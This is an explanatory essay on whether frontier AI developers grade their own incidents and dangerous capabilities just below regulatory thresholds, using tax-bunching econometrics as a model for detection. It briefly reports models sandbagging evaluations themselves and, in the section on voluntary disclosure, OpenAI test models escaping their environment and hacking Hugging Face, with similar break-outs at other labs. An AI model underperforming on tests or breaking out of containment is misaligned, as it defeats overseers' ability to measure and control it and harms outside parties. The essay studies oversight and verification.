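# Strategic self-classification: do AI developers grade their own incidents and capabilities just below the line?

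## What does an AI developer grade about itself, and what depends on the grade?

Self-classification is when a regulated party decides for itself which legal or policy category it, its product or its incident belongs in. A taxpayer does this when she reports an income that puts her in a lower tax band, and a hospital does it when it decides that a data breach is too small to report. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, classify their own incidents and models. They judge whether an incident was serious enough that they must report it to a government. Before they release a new model or use it extensively in-house, they also judge whether its abilities are dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards.

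Each judgement depends on a threshold (also "the line"), meaning the value or description at which additional duties begin. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They concede that such rules are imperfect, since most risks vary continuously and a threshold sorts them into just two categories. Some lines in AI law are numbers; California, for example, counts a model as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations. The lines for incidents and dangerous abilities are mostly descriptions, so somebody has to decide whether the facts fit them.

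A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body, describes the usual structure as "if-then". The developer sets a capability threshold by naming an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as helping a person with little training to make a chemical weapon. It then assesses its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer examines the risk more closely, adds safeguards, and decides whether they reduce the danger enough for release or further training. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks voluntarily in late 2023. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the act, reproduced in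 AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves developers to define their own thresholds and assess their own models against them.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" (broadly, certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or dangerous deception by a model) to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois have also enacted reporting laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares them with California's. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies, but a developer that decides an incident does not qualify files no form, so the state normally receives no record of that decision. Members of the public can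 submit reports through the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they would first have to know that something had happened.

### Why a threshold gives a reason to grade low

Duties that begin all at once create a notch, a threshold at which the total cost of compliance jumps instead of rising gradually. A model slightly above a capability threshold is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it, yet its developer must adopt the full set of extra safeguards, which can include tighter security, a narrower release or a later launch. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays an argument that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns.

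Let C be the cost that a developer avoids by grading low, p the chance that somebody detects the false grade, and L the loss that follows detection. For a developer that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, shading the grade pays when

C > p × L

A hypothetical developer has a new model that comes out slightly above the line. Grading it honestly would cost 10 million dollars in safeguards and delay. The developer estimates a 0.2 chance that a false grade would be detected, and a loss of 30 million dollars in fines, lawsuits and lost customers if it were. The expected loss from a false grade is then 0.2 × 30 million, or 6 million dollars, so grading falsely saves the developer 4 million on average. If outside audits raised the chance of detection to 0.4, the expected loss would be 12 million dollars, and the honest grade would be cheaper by 2 million. The two costs are equal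 when the chance of detection is 1/3, and above that the honest grade is cheaper.

The same reasoning explains why one would look for understated grades *just* below the line. A developer whose model is well under the threshold has no reason to misreport, and one whose model is far above it would have to misreport by a wide margin, which would probably be easier to detect. The temptation is strongest where a small adjustment, perhaps no larger than the ordinary noise in a test, removes the whole duty.

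SB 53 caps the civil penalty at 1 million dollars per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. In the hypothetical case, a single fine at that cap would not outweigh the saving of 10 million dollars, even if detection were certain. For L to outweigh the saving, most of it would have to come from repeated violations, private lawsuits or damage to the developer's reputation.

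There are reasons to think that p is low as well. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and so relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. For incidents, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early and have the least institutional incentive to report it. These papers argue from the design of the system and do not estimate p. SB 53 also protects employees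 who report violations, which raises p by an unknown amount.

### Four ways of ending up below a line

A developer can end up below a line by changing its conduct, reporting a lower figure, choosing the favourable reading of vague wording, or not investigating. Whether any of these is illegal depends on the law. California's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a large developer that honestly but wrongly decides that an incident falls below the line still commits a separate violation by failing to report it.

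Changing conduct is lawful, and often it is what the authors of a rule hoped for. A company might train a smaller model, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is a real response: the developer reports the truth, and the truth is that it stayed below the line. It can still disappoint a regulator. A developer that keeps a powerful model in-house avoids the public transparency report that California requires at deployment, even though some of the risk remains. (Large developers must still send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.)

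Reporting a lower figure is a reporting response because it changes only the account of the conduct. If a model scores 62 on a test where the line is 60, and the developer writes down 58, that is plain deception. A subtler version is to test the model with poor tools or too little time and present the result as its full ability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on such tests "sandbagging". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people often think of it as something developers would do to get a more favourable result from an outside evaluator, although some models have done it themselves. A developer that knowingly publishes such a result as a fair measure could hardly claim good faith.

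Vague wording gives developers more room to grade themselves below the line, and much of this is lawful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that thresholds often do not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert attacker, so a company can underestimate the risk by testing without experts. Incident rules have similar gaps. SB 53 measures catastrophic harm by what arises from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related events, so a developer could treat a string of connected harms as many small ones. The EU's rules for financial firms, by contrast, require them to combine incidents that share a root cause. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after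 it passed.

A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a developer's favourable reading of its own framework. OpenAI had graded its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with high cyber risk. OpenAI said in the model's safety report that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

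The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it was confident that it had complied. It gave the model the higher grade for cyber risk and published its reading of the framework openly, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the decision. But it published that reading in the report accompanying the release, when it already knew what the stricter reading would require. These facts don't establish whether OpenAI's reading was sincere.

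Not investigating is the least visible of the four. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer *discovers* a critical safety incident, so it may never start for an anomaly that nobody examines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a related habit in cyber insurance, where fear of liability leads companies to suppress forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. SB 53 does not require developers to investigate every anomaly, but a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. A developer that skipped steps it promised in the framework would breach the act. A developer that announced it had found no incidents, without mentioning that it had not looked, would be making a misleading statement.

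### Reasons to grade high

The inequality above omits what a developer gains from a severe grade. If that gain is B, shading pays only when C > p × L + B. In the hypothetical case with p at 0.2, a gain of 5 million dollars would mean shading no longer pays, because 6 million plus 5 million exceeds the 10 million saved.

One source of B is caution. Tests can miss abilities that a better prompt or better tools would bring out, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading the results as lower bounds. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, requires a developer to apply safeguards as though a model had a hazardous ability unless the developer can show with reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks it. Under this precautionary classification, an inconclusive test leads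 to the higher grade, which reduces a developer's incentive to leave the question unsettled. A developer in real doubt may choose the higher grade even without such a rule, because it thinks an unnecessary safeguard is a smaller mistake than a missing one.

Liability and reputation can also give a developer reason to choose the more severe grade. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure combined with outside verification may reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, and that public comparison can set off a "race to the top" in safety practice. Anterola and colleagues worry that one company's weaker or less checkable threshold will instead put pressure on the others to match it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers and courts can tell an honest grade from an understated one.

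Publicity is a further complication, because a developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In summer 2026, OpenAI said that its coming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). A pause sets back a developer's work, so it is some evidence that OpenAI was sincere, but the statement also advertised the model, whether or not OpenAI meant it to.

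Developers sometimes disclose incidents when no law requires it. In late July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal test escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the event did not trigger SB 53 and that OpenAI revealed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs days later. These disclosures are evidence against the view that developers say as little as they can. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the break-in had an outside victim and OpenAI could not be sure of keeping it quiet.

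### Telling a strategic grade from an honest mistake

A low grade that turns out to be wrong does not show that the developer lowered it on purpose. Honest mistakes usually fall on both sides of the truth, so errors that nearly all favour the developer would be suspicious. For model abilities, even that pattern is not enough, because tests tend to miss abilities and honest errors will also lean low. It matters more whether the errors are concentrated among models that belong just above the line. Suppose that poor testing takes ten points off every model's score. A model that deserves 95 then gets 85, and one that deserves 65 gets 55, wherever the line is. If the line were at 60, a developer grading strategically would leave the 95 alone and lower the 65 to below 60. If the line were at 80, it would instead lower scores that belong just above 80.

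Grades that change with the stakes would be a further sign. If low grades became rarer once audits began, with no change in the models, then p was influencing the grades. Uneven effort would be another sign, such as repeating every test that came out above the line and none that came out below. Knowing when a developer settled on its reading of an unclear term also helps, because a reading fixed before the test cannot have been chosen to suit the result. Outside experts could also grade the same cases without knowing which answer triggers a duty.

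All of this requires records that the developer either does not control or agrees to open. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that an independent dataset, which the research organisation Transluce built from public traces, moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Evidence of motive is harder to get because it is in internal messages, drafts and staff memories. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave a group of outside investigators limited access, but according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when.

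## How is bunching measured, and what can it not show?

Economists who study tax thresholds usually can't read anyone's internal messages either, so they look at how thousands of tax returns are distributed around the line. If the number of returns changes smoothly across income levels except for a pile just below a threshold, the threshold has probably affected what people earned or reported. Economists call this pile bunching. The excess mass is the number of returns in it beyond those expected without the threshold. Nobody can observe that expected number, so the method depends on estimating it well.

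### From a histogram to an estimate

The usual solution is to estimate the expected number from cases further from the line. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a set of studies of Pakistani tax records, describes the procedure. The researcher sorts the cases into narrow bins, counts the cases in each, and sets aside the bins around the line, where the threshold may have changed the counts. She then fits a smooth curve to the remaining bins, usually a polynomial (a curve built from powers of income), and extends it across the excluded window. The height of the curve is the expected count in each excluded bin. The excess mass, B, is

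B = sum of (observed count − expected count), over the excluded bins below the line

Suppose a law requires companies to report any security incident that affects more than 2,000 users, and a researcher has a record of every incident, reported or not. Away from the 2,000-user threshold, there are about 10 incidents for each number of affected users, so a bin five users wide should contain about 50.

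| Users affected | Expected incidents | Observed incidents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,991–1,995 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 1,996–2,000 | 50 | 120 | +70 |
| 2,001–2,005 | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| 2,006–2,010 | 50 | 25 | −25 |
| 2,011–2,015 | 50 | 35 | −15 |

The two bins below the line contain 180 incidents where the curve predicts 100, so B is 80. To turn this into the size of the response, the researcher divides by h0, the expected density at the line, which is 10 incidents per affected user:

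shift ≈ B / h0 = 80 / 10 = 8 users

The 80 extra incidents must have come from above the line. With 10 incidents expected at each user count, they would fill the 8 counts from 2,001 to 2,008, so the marginal case (the one that moved furthest) would otherwise have affected 2,008 users. This assumes that the expected density is roughly flat near the line and that all companies respond alike. In the table, the missing incidents are spread as far as 2,015, so the companies evidently differ, and 8 users is better read as an average across them.

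The researcher also has to choose the window's width. The pile below a line is usually sharp enough to set the lower edge by eye. The missing cases above it are more spread out, so Waseem moved the upper edge outwards until the missing cases equalled the excess ones, as in the table. To find the margin of error for B, he repeatedly resampled the errors of the fitted curve and re-estimated B each time.

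Real distributions are bumpy, so the estimator will find some excess even at points where no rule applies. *The Costs of Firm Growth*, a study of Italian businesses by Miglino and Roma, checked for this by running the same calculation at artificial thresholds every 5,000 euros of company revenue. The excess below the limit for a flat-rate tax on the self-employed was larger than at 99.9 percent of the artificial thresholds, which is hard to attribute to noise. There was also an excess below the revenue at which companies must appoint a board of auditors, but about three in ten of the artificial thresholds showed an excess at least as large.

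### Kinks, notches and the gap above the line

Much of the early research concerned kinks rather than notches. At a kink, the rate on each additional unit changes but the total does not jump. If the tax rate goes from 0 to 15 percent at some income, the next dollar earned adds 15 cents of tax. At a notch the total jumps, as in Waseem's example of a self-employed Pakistani earning 500,000 rupees, for whom one more rupee of income brought 12,500 rupees of extra tax.

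In theory, a kink should produce a spike, with many people earning exactly the amount at which the tax rate changes. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (1999) found no such spikes in American tax returns and explained that people control their incomes only imperfectly, which turns a spike into a hump. In the published version, Saez (2010) found humps only at the start of the first tax bracket and at one point in a tax credit for low earners.

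A small hump is hard to interpret. Perhaps people hardly care about the tax, or perhaps they care a great deal but don't know the rules or can't easily change their hours. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, pointed out that a notch helps to separate these explanations because it should also leave a gap. A self-employed person earning 505,000 rupees in Pakistan could work less, earn 500,000 and take home more money. Nobody who understood the schedule and was free to adjust would stay at 505,000, so the people who remain there are a measure of friction (inattention, habit and the cost of changing). If a is the share who remain,

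a = observed cases / expected cases, in the range just above the line

bunching without friction ≈ B / (1 − a)

In the incident example, suppose that reporting is so expensive that any company able to stay out of the range from 2,001 to 2,005 would do so. That bin contains 10 incidents instead of the expected 50, so a is 0.2. Without friction, B would be 80 / 0.8 = 100, and the shift would be 10 users instead of 8. The correction can be much larger. About 90 percent of Pakistani wage earners in such ranges had not moved, which implies that bunching would have been ten times greater without friction.

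This correction makes less sense for self-classification. Some of the 10 companies left in the gap may have overlooked the rule, but others may have honestly counted and reported 2,003 users. Dividing by 1 − a would then estimate how much bunching there would be if the honest companies misreported their counts.

### Testing for a jump at the line

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposes a test for a simpler question, whether the number of cases jumps at the line. McCrary imagines a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients learn of the plan, room A will become crowded.

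The test starts from a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which straddles the line. The researcher smooths the counts separately on each side, giving the most weight to the nearest bins, and compares the heights at which the two curves reach the line. If f− is the height just below and f+ the height just above, the quantity of interest is

θ = ln f+ − ln f−

θ is zero when there is no jump. If the curves in the incident example reached the line at 20 incidents per user from below and 4 from above, θ would be ln(4/20), or about −1.6. Dividing θ by its standard error shows whether a jump of that size could easily be chance. McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives and found no jump at 50 percent, where voters can hardly coordinate to produce a narrow win. He found strong evidence of a jump in votes among the members themselves, who can trade favours and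 whose leaders tend to call votes they expect to win narrowly.

The test works only if the people manipulating cases all move them in the same direction. McCrary describes teachers grading an exam that decides which pupils go to summer school. They fail some pupils who barely passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who barely failed but would not benefit. The histogram has no jump, even though the teachers altered many scores. AI grades could have the same problem if some developers graded borderline models down while an equal number graded theirs up as a precaution, because the two would cancel out. The conference paper *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) adds that conventional tests of this kind can perform poorly when the variable is discrete, such as a count of people.

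### What an excess below the line leaves open

The expected counts come from an assumption about what the distribution would look like without the line. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that this problem goes deeper than the choice of curve. The size of the pile depends on both how strongly people respond and how many of them would have been near the line anyway, so its size alone can't determine either. In the incident example, 80 extra incidents imply a shift of 8 users if the density just above the line would have been 10 incidents per user, 4 users if it would have been 20, and 16 users if it would have been 5.

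Tax economists usually want to estimate the elasticity, the percentage by which income changes when the share of each extra dollar that people keep changes by one percent. Blomquist and colleagues constructed one income distribution that was equally consistent with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. They accept that the width of the gap above a notch could in principle identify the elasticity, but note that clean gaps do not occur in real data.

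In defence, Waseem argues that smoothness is a weak assumption and that friction explains why the gaps are only partial. His correction for friction assumes that it is about the same across the affected range, which he concedes is a considerably stronger assumption. Blomquist and colleagues suggest two alternatives. A researcher can set limits on how high or low the hidden density might be and accept a range of answers, or compare periods or groups with different rules, provided that people's preferences are otherwise the same. Waseem reports a case of the second kind. When Pakistan suspended a minimum tax on companies in 2008, the bunching at the old line disappeared, which is good evidence that the line had caused it.

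The critique matters most for estimating the size of the response. For example, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf found in *Bunching at the Kink* that several models of prescription drug spending could reproduce the same bunching but gave very different predictions of how patients would respond to other insurance contracts. Researchers can test whether grades gather below a line without estimating an elasticity, but they still need to rule out a cluster that would have been there without the line.

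Rounding is a common cause of such clusters. Waseem found that self-employed Pakistanis tended to report incomes in even thousands, with larger heaps at multiples of 5,000 or 10,000. Tax thresholds are usually round numbers too, so he compared each threshold with equally round numbers where the tax did not change. In the incident example, if 1,900 and 2,100 each had 50 more incidents than the curve predicted, rounding would explain 50 of the 80 extra incidents at 2,000. The remaining 30 would imply a shift of only 3 users. Rounding may also explain the spike at 500 in American data on health breaches, since 500 is both a legal threshold and a natural guess.

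Missing records can also create a false pattern. Americans with very low incomes did not have to file tax returns, so Saez worried in 1999 that missing non-filers, rather than bunching, had produced the irregular shape around the lowest kink. He checked people who were expecting a refund, since they had a reason to file whatever their income, and found the same shape. Cases can also be missing above the line. Marx (2018), in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information*, studied an income limit above which American charities had to file a longer form. Some kept their income below the limit, but a larger share failed to file when they first exceeded it, which biases the standard estimate.

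The loss of records is much worse for AI incidents. Developers normally file nothing about incidents they place below the line, so a regulator's own files would lack everything on that side of the histogram. At best, a researcher could look for a dip in reports just above the line.

Even a complete histogram would not separate a real response from a reporting response. An intrusion that a company contains at 1,998 users falls in the same bin as one where the company finds 2,005 affected users and reports 1,998. Tax researchers need further data to tell the two responses apart. Kleven and Waseem compared people's taxable incomes with the wages that employers had reported separately, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. Marx followed the same charities over many years and found that those staying below the limit had permanently lower incomes, which suggests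 they had really given up money.

The estimator also measures only responses near the line. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) found that a Finnish payroll-tax notch reduced the number of firms even at more than eight times the threshold, because a firm that holds back one year starts the next from a lower base. By the same logic, a developer that slowed its work well before a capability threshold would not show up as bunching.

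### Why AI developers leave no histogram to inspect

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. Suppose that five developers each release four models a year and grade every model for three dangerous abilities. That makes 60 grades a year, most of them probably nowhere near a line. Suppose that after several years 20 grades have fallen close to one, and that honest grading would put about 10 on each side. McCrary's formula for the standard error of θ is then approximately

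√(4.8 × (1/10 + 1/10)) ≈ 0.98

The result would be significant at the conventional 5 percent level only if the density differed about sevenfold across the line. With 1,000 cases on each side, a difference of about 20 percent would be enough. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and the smallest datasets McCrary tried it on had 1,000 observations in total. The AI grades would also be less informative than 20 independent cases, because a developer often tests successive models with the same staff and methods.

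Thresholds defined in words cause a separate problem. A tax return shows how far a person's income is from the line, but a grade of "high" records only which side the developer chose, so researchers can't tell which models are *just* below. Some developers publish test scores, but they use different tests, so researchers can't simply pool the scores into one histogram. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations provides a common scale, but it doesn't increase the number of models available to study.

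### Four substitute tests

With so few cases, it makes more sense to examine each one closely. Four comparisons could provide some of the evidence a histogram would, but an investigator would need to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

Researchers can compare a developer's grade with later evidence about the same model. If a developer grades a model below the line in March and users get it to show the dangerous ability in June, the grade was too low. It was unreasonable only if the developer could have found the ability with the tools it had in March. The comparison is also biased toward finding grades that were too low, because people notice when a supposedly safe model turns out to be dangerous but seldom check whether a model with strong safeguards needed them.

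Grades from an outsider allow a more direct comparison, as employers' wage reports did in Pakistan. The outsider should have the same access to the model as the developer and should settle on a grade before seeing the developer's. An outsider with weaker tools would also tend to miss abilities, and might agree with a grade that was too low. Even a few cases can be informative. If eight disagreements are independent and honest ones are equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least seven favour the developer is 9/256, about 3.5 percent.

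A third comparison is between the date a developer moves a model to a higher grade and the date the required safeguards are ready. There is no obvious reason for model abilities and security projects to reach their milestones in the same week. If the two dates repeatedly coincide, the developer may be delaying the higher grade until it has the safeguards that grade requires. But the dates will also coincide if the developer delays a dangerous model until the safeguards are finished, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to check whether the developer had already released, under the lower grade, a model that scored about as well on the same tests.

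Finally, one can check whether a developer changes its definitions as a model nears the line. This requires dated versions of the safety framework and the test results the developer had at the time of each change. A revision is suspicious if it raises the line or narrows a term shortly before a model would have crossed the line, especially if the model would have received the higher grade under the old wording. But the developer may have a good reason to revise a definition then, since people often don't notice unclear wording until a real model comes close. It would help to know how often the developer revises definitions when no model is near the line, and whether some of its revisions make the line stricter.

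## Do taxpayers keep themselves below tax thresholds?

Tax authorities have thousands or even millions of returns on both sides of a threshold, data that an AI regulator lacks. These returns show that taxpayers often keep themselves below a threshold, even when crossing it brings only more paperwork or a higher risk of an audit. The average adjustment is small, usually about 2 percent of the threshold or less, and at some thresholds there is none.

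### What taxpayers avoid, and by how much

A British business must register for value-added tax (VAT) once its annual sales pass a threshold, and it then owes VAT on all its taxable sales. Suppose a hairdresser takes £84,000 a year from her customers and can't raise her prices. If she had to register, she would owe £14,000 of that at a VAT rate of 20 percent, less any VAT she could reclaim on her supplies. She might keep more money by staying below the threshold, either by closing for a few weeks or by leaving some cash out of her books. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2019) linked the VAT and corporation tax records of almost a million companies from 2004 to 2014. It found a clear cluster of companies with sales just below the threshold, which rose over that period from £58,000 to £81,000.

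In Spain, companies with more than 6 million euros in annual revenue faced more scrutiny but no new tax. They came under the Large Taxpayers' Unit, a branch of the tax authority with more auditors per company and better qualified ones. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenues between 3 and 9 million euros from 1995 to 2007. Firms near the threshold lowered their reported revenue by 94,000 euros on average. That average includes firms that did not respond to the threshold. Those that did respond lowered their reported revenue by between 276,000 and 520,000 euros.

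Delhi's three sales thresholds determined only whether a firm filed VAT returns annually, twice a year, quarterly or monthly, based on the sales it had reported the previous year. In *Red Tape?*, Luksic and Mittal (2019) studied the returns of about 300,000 firms from 2010 to 2015 and found bunching at all three thresholds. The government then abolished the two lower thresholds, and a year later the top one. Bunching stopped at each threshold as soon as it was abolished, which is strong evidence that the filing rules had caused the bunching.

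Until 2008, American charities had to file the full Form 990 instead of a shorter one once their gross receipts passed $100,000. *Regulatory Hurdles and Growth of Charitable Organizations* (Marx, 2012) reports official estimates that the full form took 260 hours and the short one 164. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2024) estimates that 2.6 percent of the charities about to rise just above the threshold held their receipts below it. Another 8 percent dropped out of the data, and accounting for them reduced the estimated shift from $753 to $403.

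From 2004, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) required American corporations with at least $10 million in assets to file an extra schedule, and audited them much more often than slightly smaller ones. In *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) used the returns of all American C corporations (companies that pay tax on their own profits) from 2000 to 2010. They found that companies near the $10 million threshold reported about $0.5 million less in assets in 2004 and 2005.

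The table compares the responses, with the shift defined as in the incident example. For Britain and Delhi, the shift is the published estimate multiplied by the width of the histogram's bins.

| Study | Line | What begins above it | Shift | Shift as share of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | £58,000–81,000 of sales | VAT | about £1,400 | about 2% |
| Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez | 6 million euros of revenue | Closer monitoring | 94,000 euros | 1.6% |
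| Luksic and Mittal | 1 million rupees of sales | 2 returns a year instead of 1 | 8,000–15,000 rupees | 0.8–1.5% |
| Luksic and Mittal | 5 million rupees of sales | 4 returns instead of 2 | 10,000–13,000 rupees | 0.2–0.3% |
| Luksic and Mittal | 50 million rupees of sales | 12 returns instead of 4 | 560,000–890,000 rupees | 1.1–1.8% |
| Marx | $100,000 of receipts | Longer form | $403 | 0.4% |
| DeBacker and colleagues | $10 million of assets | More audits, extra schedule | $0.5 million | 5% |

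The published estimates for Delhi range from 0.28 at the lowest threshold to 2.98 at the highest, but they are measured in histogram bins, and the bins at the highest threshold were ten times as wide. The response at the highest threshold was far larger in rupees than at the lowest, but fairly similar as a share of the threshold.

### Lower sales or lower reporting?

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at Spanish firms' reported spending on materials and wages, as a share of reported revenue, to find out whether the firms sold less or only reported lower sales.

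If firms had really cut their sales to stay below 6 million euros, they would be more productive than other firms of that size, since they could have grown larger. They would need less material and labour for each euro of sales, so material and labour costs as shares of sales would both be lower just below the line than just above it.

Firms that hid sales but reported their costs honestly would produce the opposite pattern. If a firm with 6.2 million euros of revenue, 4.8 million of material costs and 620,000 of wages reports only 5.95 million of revenue, its materials share rises from 77 to 81 percent and its wage share from 10.0 to 10.4 percent. Both shares would therefore be high just below the line and lower just above it.

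A firm that cheats on revenue may also cheat on costs. Overstating its spending on materials reduces both its corporate tax and its VAT. Wages are deductible too, but payroll taxes took 38 percent of them, more than the 30 to 35 percent that the deduction saved in corporate tax. The firm therefore gained by paying some wages off the books. If the firm in the example reported wages of 560,000 euros, its wage share would fall to 9.4 percent while its materials share stayed high.

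| Explanation | Materials share on crossing the line | Wage share on crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Firms sold less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hid sales only | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hid sales and misreported costs | Falls | Rises |
| Actual Spanish data | Fell from almost 80% to 78% | Rose from 10% to 11% |

The data match the third explanation, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that the firms were mostly evading tax rather than shrinking. They say the test does not identify causes but does rule out shrinking as the whole explanation. Alternatively, firms with many workers may find it harder to cheat, because any employee could expose them, which would leave firms with higher wage bills above the line. The researchers found no significant link between the typical number of employees in an industry and the amount of bunching. However, that comparison covers only 16 industries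 and is weak evidence about differences between firms in the same industry.

Their data also show that a bunching estimate can miss a lot of misreporting. Reported taxable profit averaged about 5 percent of revenue below the line and 6 percent above it, and the gap persisted well away from the line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this as a sign that smaller firms in general were under-reporting, including many that would have avoided the unit without adjusting their revenue. A smooth histogram of revenue would therefore not have shown that these firms were honest.

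Luksic and Mittal compared Delhi firms just below the top threshold with firms just above it, quarter by quarter. The firms below reported unusually low sales in the last quarter of the tax year and recovered more strongly in the next, which suggests that they moved some sales past the year's end. The recovery was smaller than the earlier shortfall, so some sales probably never appeared in any return. But reported sales look the same whether a firm postpones a sale only on paper or actually delivers the goods later. Luksic and Mittal offer further evidence against a real cut in business: manufacturers bunched about as much as shopkeepers, even though halting production would be costly for them.

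The American studies found more signs of real responses. Marx estimates that charities approaching the threshold were 5.3 percentage points less likely to cross it the next year, and still 1 to 2 points less likely about a decade later.

DeBacker and colleagues reasoned that a corporation hiding assets would look unusually profitable, because it would be earning money from assets missing from its tax return. Corporations just below the line did not have higher returns on their reported assets, which suggests that they really did hold fewer assets. This evidence is fairly weak, and DeBacker and colleagues call it only suggestive. Hiding 5 percent of assets would raise a 4 percent return to only about 4.2 percent, and many of the companies just below the line would have been there anyway. The study also lacked data on intangible assets such as patents, which are among the easiest to misstate.

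### Why outside records reduce misreporting

When a steelmaker sells to a car-parts company, the buyer wants the purchase on record because it can deduct the cost and reclaim the VAT. If the steelmaker leaves the sale out of its own return, the two firms' records won't match. Spanish firms must report the value of their transactions with each supplier and client, and the tax authority uses computers to check for such mismatches. To hide the sale safely, the steelmaker would have to persuade the buyer to give up its deduction. A restaurant can hide sales more easily because its customers gain nothing by keeping their receipts.

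Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite experimental evidence that people comply much more fully on income that someone else also reports than on income only they report. They also describe a scheme in the Brazilian state of São Paulo that gave shoppers lottery entries and tax rebates for collecting receipts. It affected the sales reported by retailers much more than those reported by wholesalers, whose business customers already had a reason to keep records.

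Outside records are less useful when they cover only part of the calculation. In Ecuador, firms responded to better records of their revenues by inflating their reported costs. Small American businesses did the same after card companies began reporting the businesses' sales, and their reported taxable income hardly changed.

Spanish firms with well-documented sales bunched most, contrary to what this would suggest. In industries such as metal manufacturing, which sell less than a tenth of their output to consumers, the average shift was between 110,000 and 150,000 euros. For retailers, restaurants and hotels it was 60,000 to 70,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez explain that the records existed on both sides of the line, but the Large Taxpayers' Unit had the staff to follow them up. A manufacturer evading tax therefore had more to fear from the unit, and more reason to stay below the line,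 than a restaurant whose cash sales even a skilled auditor could not trace.

### Lines where taxpayers did not bunch

The IRS data that show corporations bunching in 2004 show no bunching in some other years. In 2000, the IRS created a division to monitor large businesses, with a threshold of $5 million in assets that it raised to $10 million in 2002. DeBacker and colleagues found no bunching at either threshold through 2003, although by then the audit rate was 7.5 percentage points higher just above $10 million than just below it. The gap widened to 13.7 points in 2004–05, and bunching began. Bunching disappeared when the gap shrank to about 4 points at the end of the decade.

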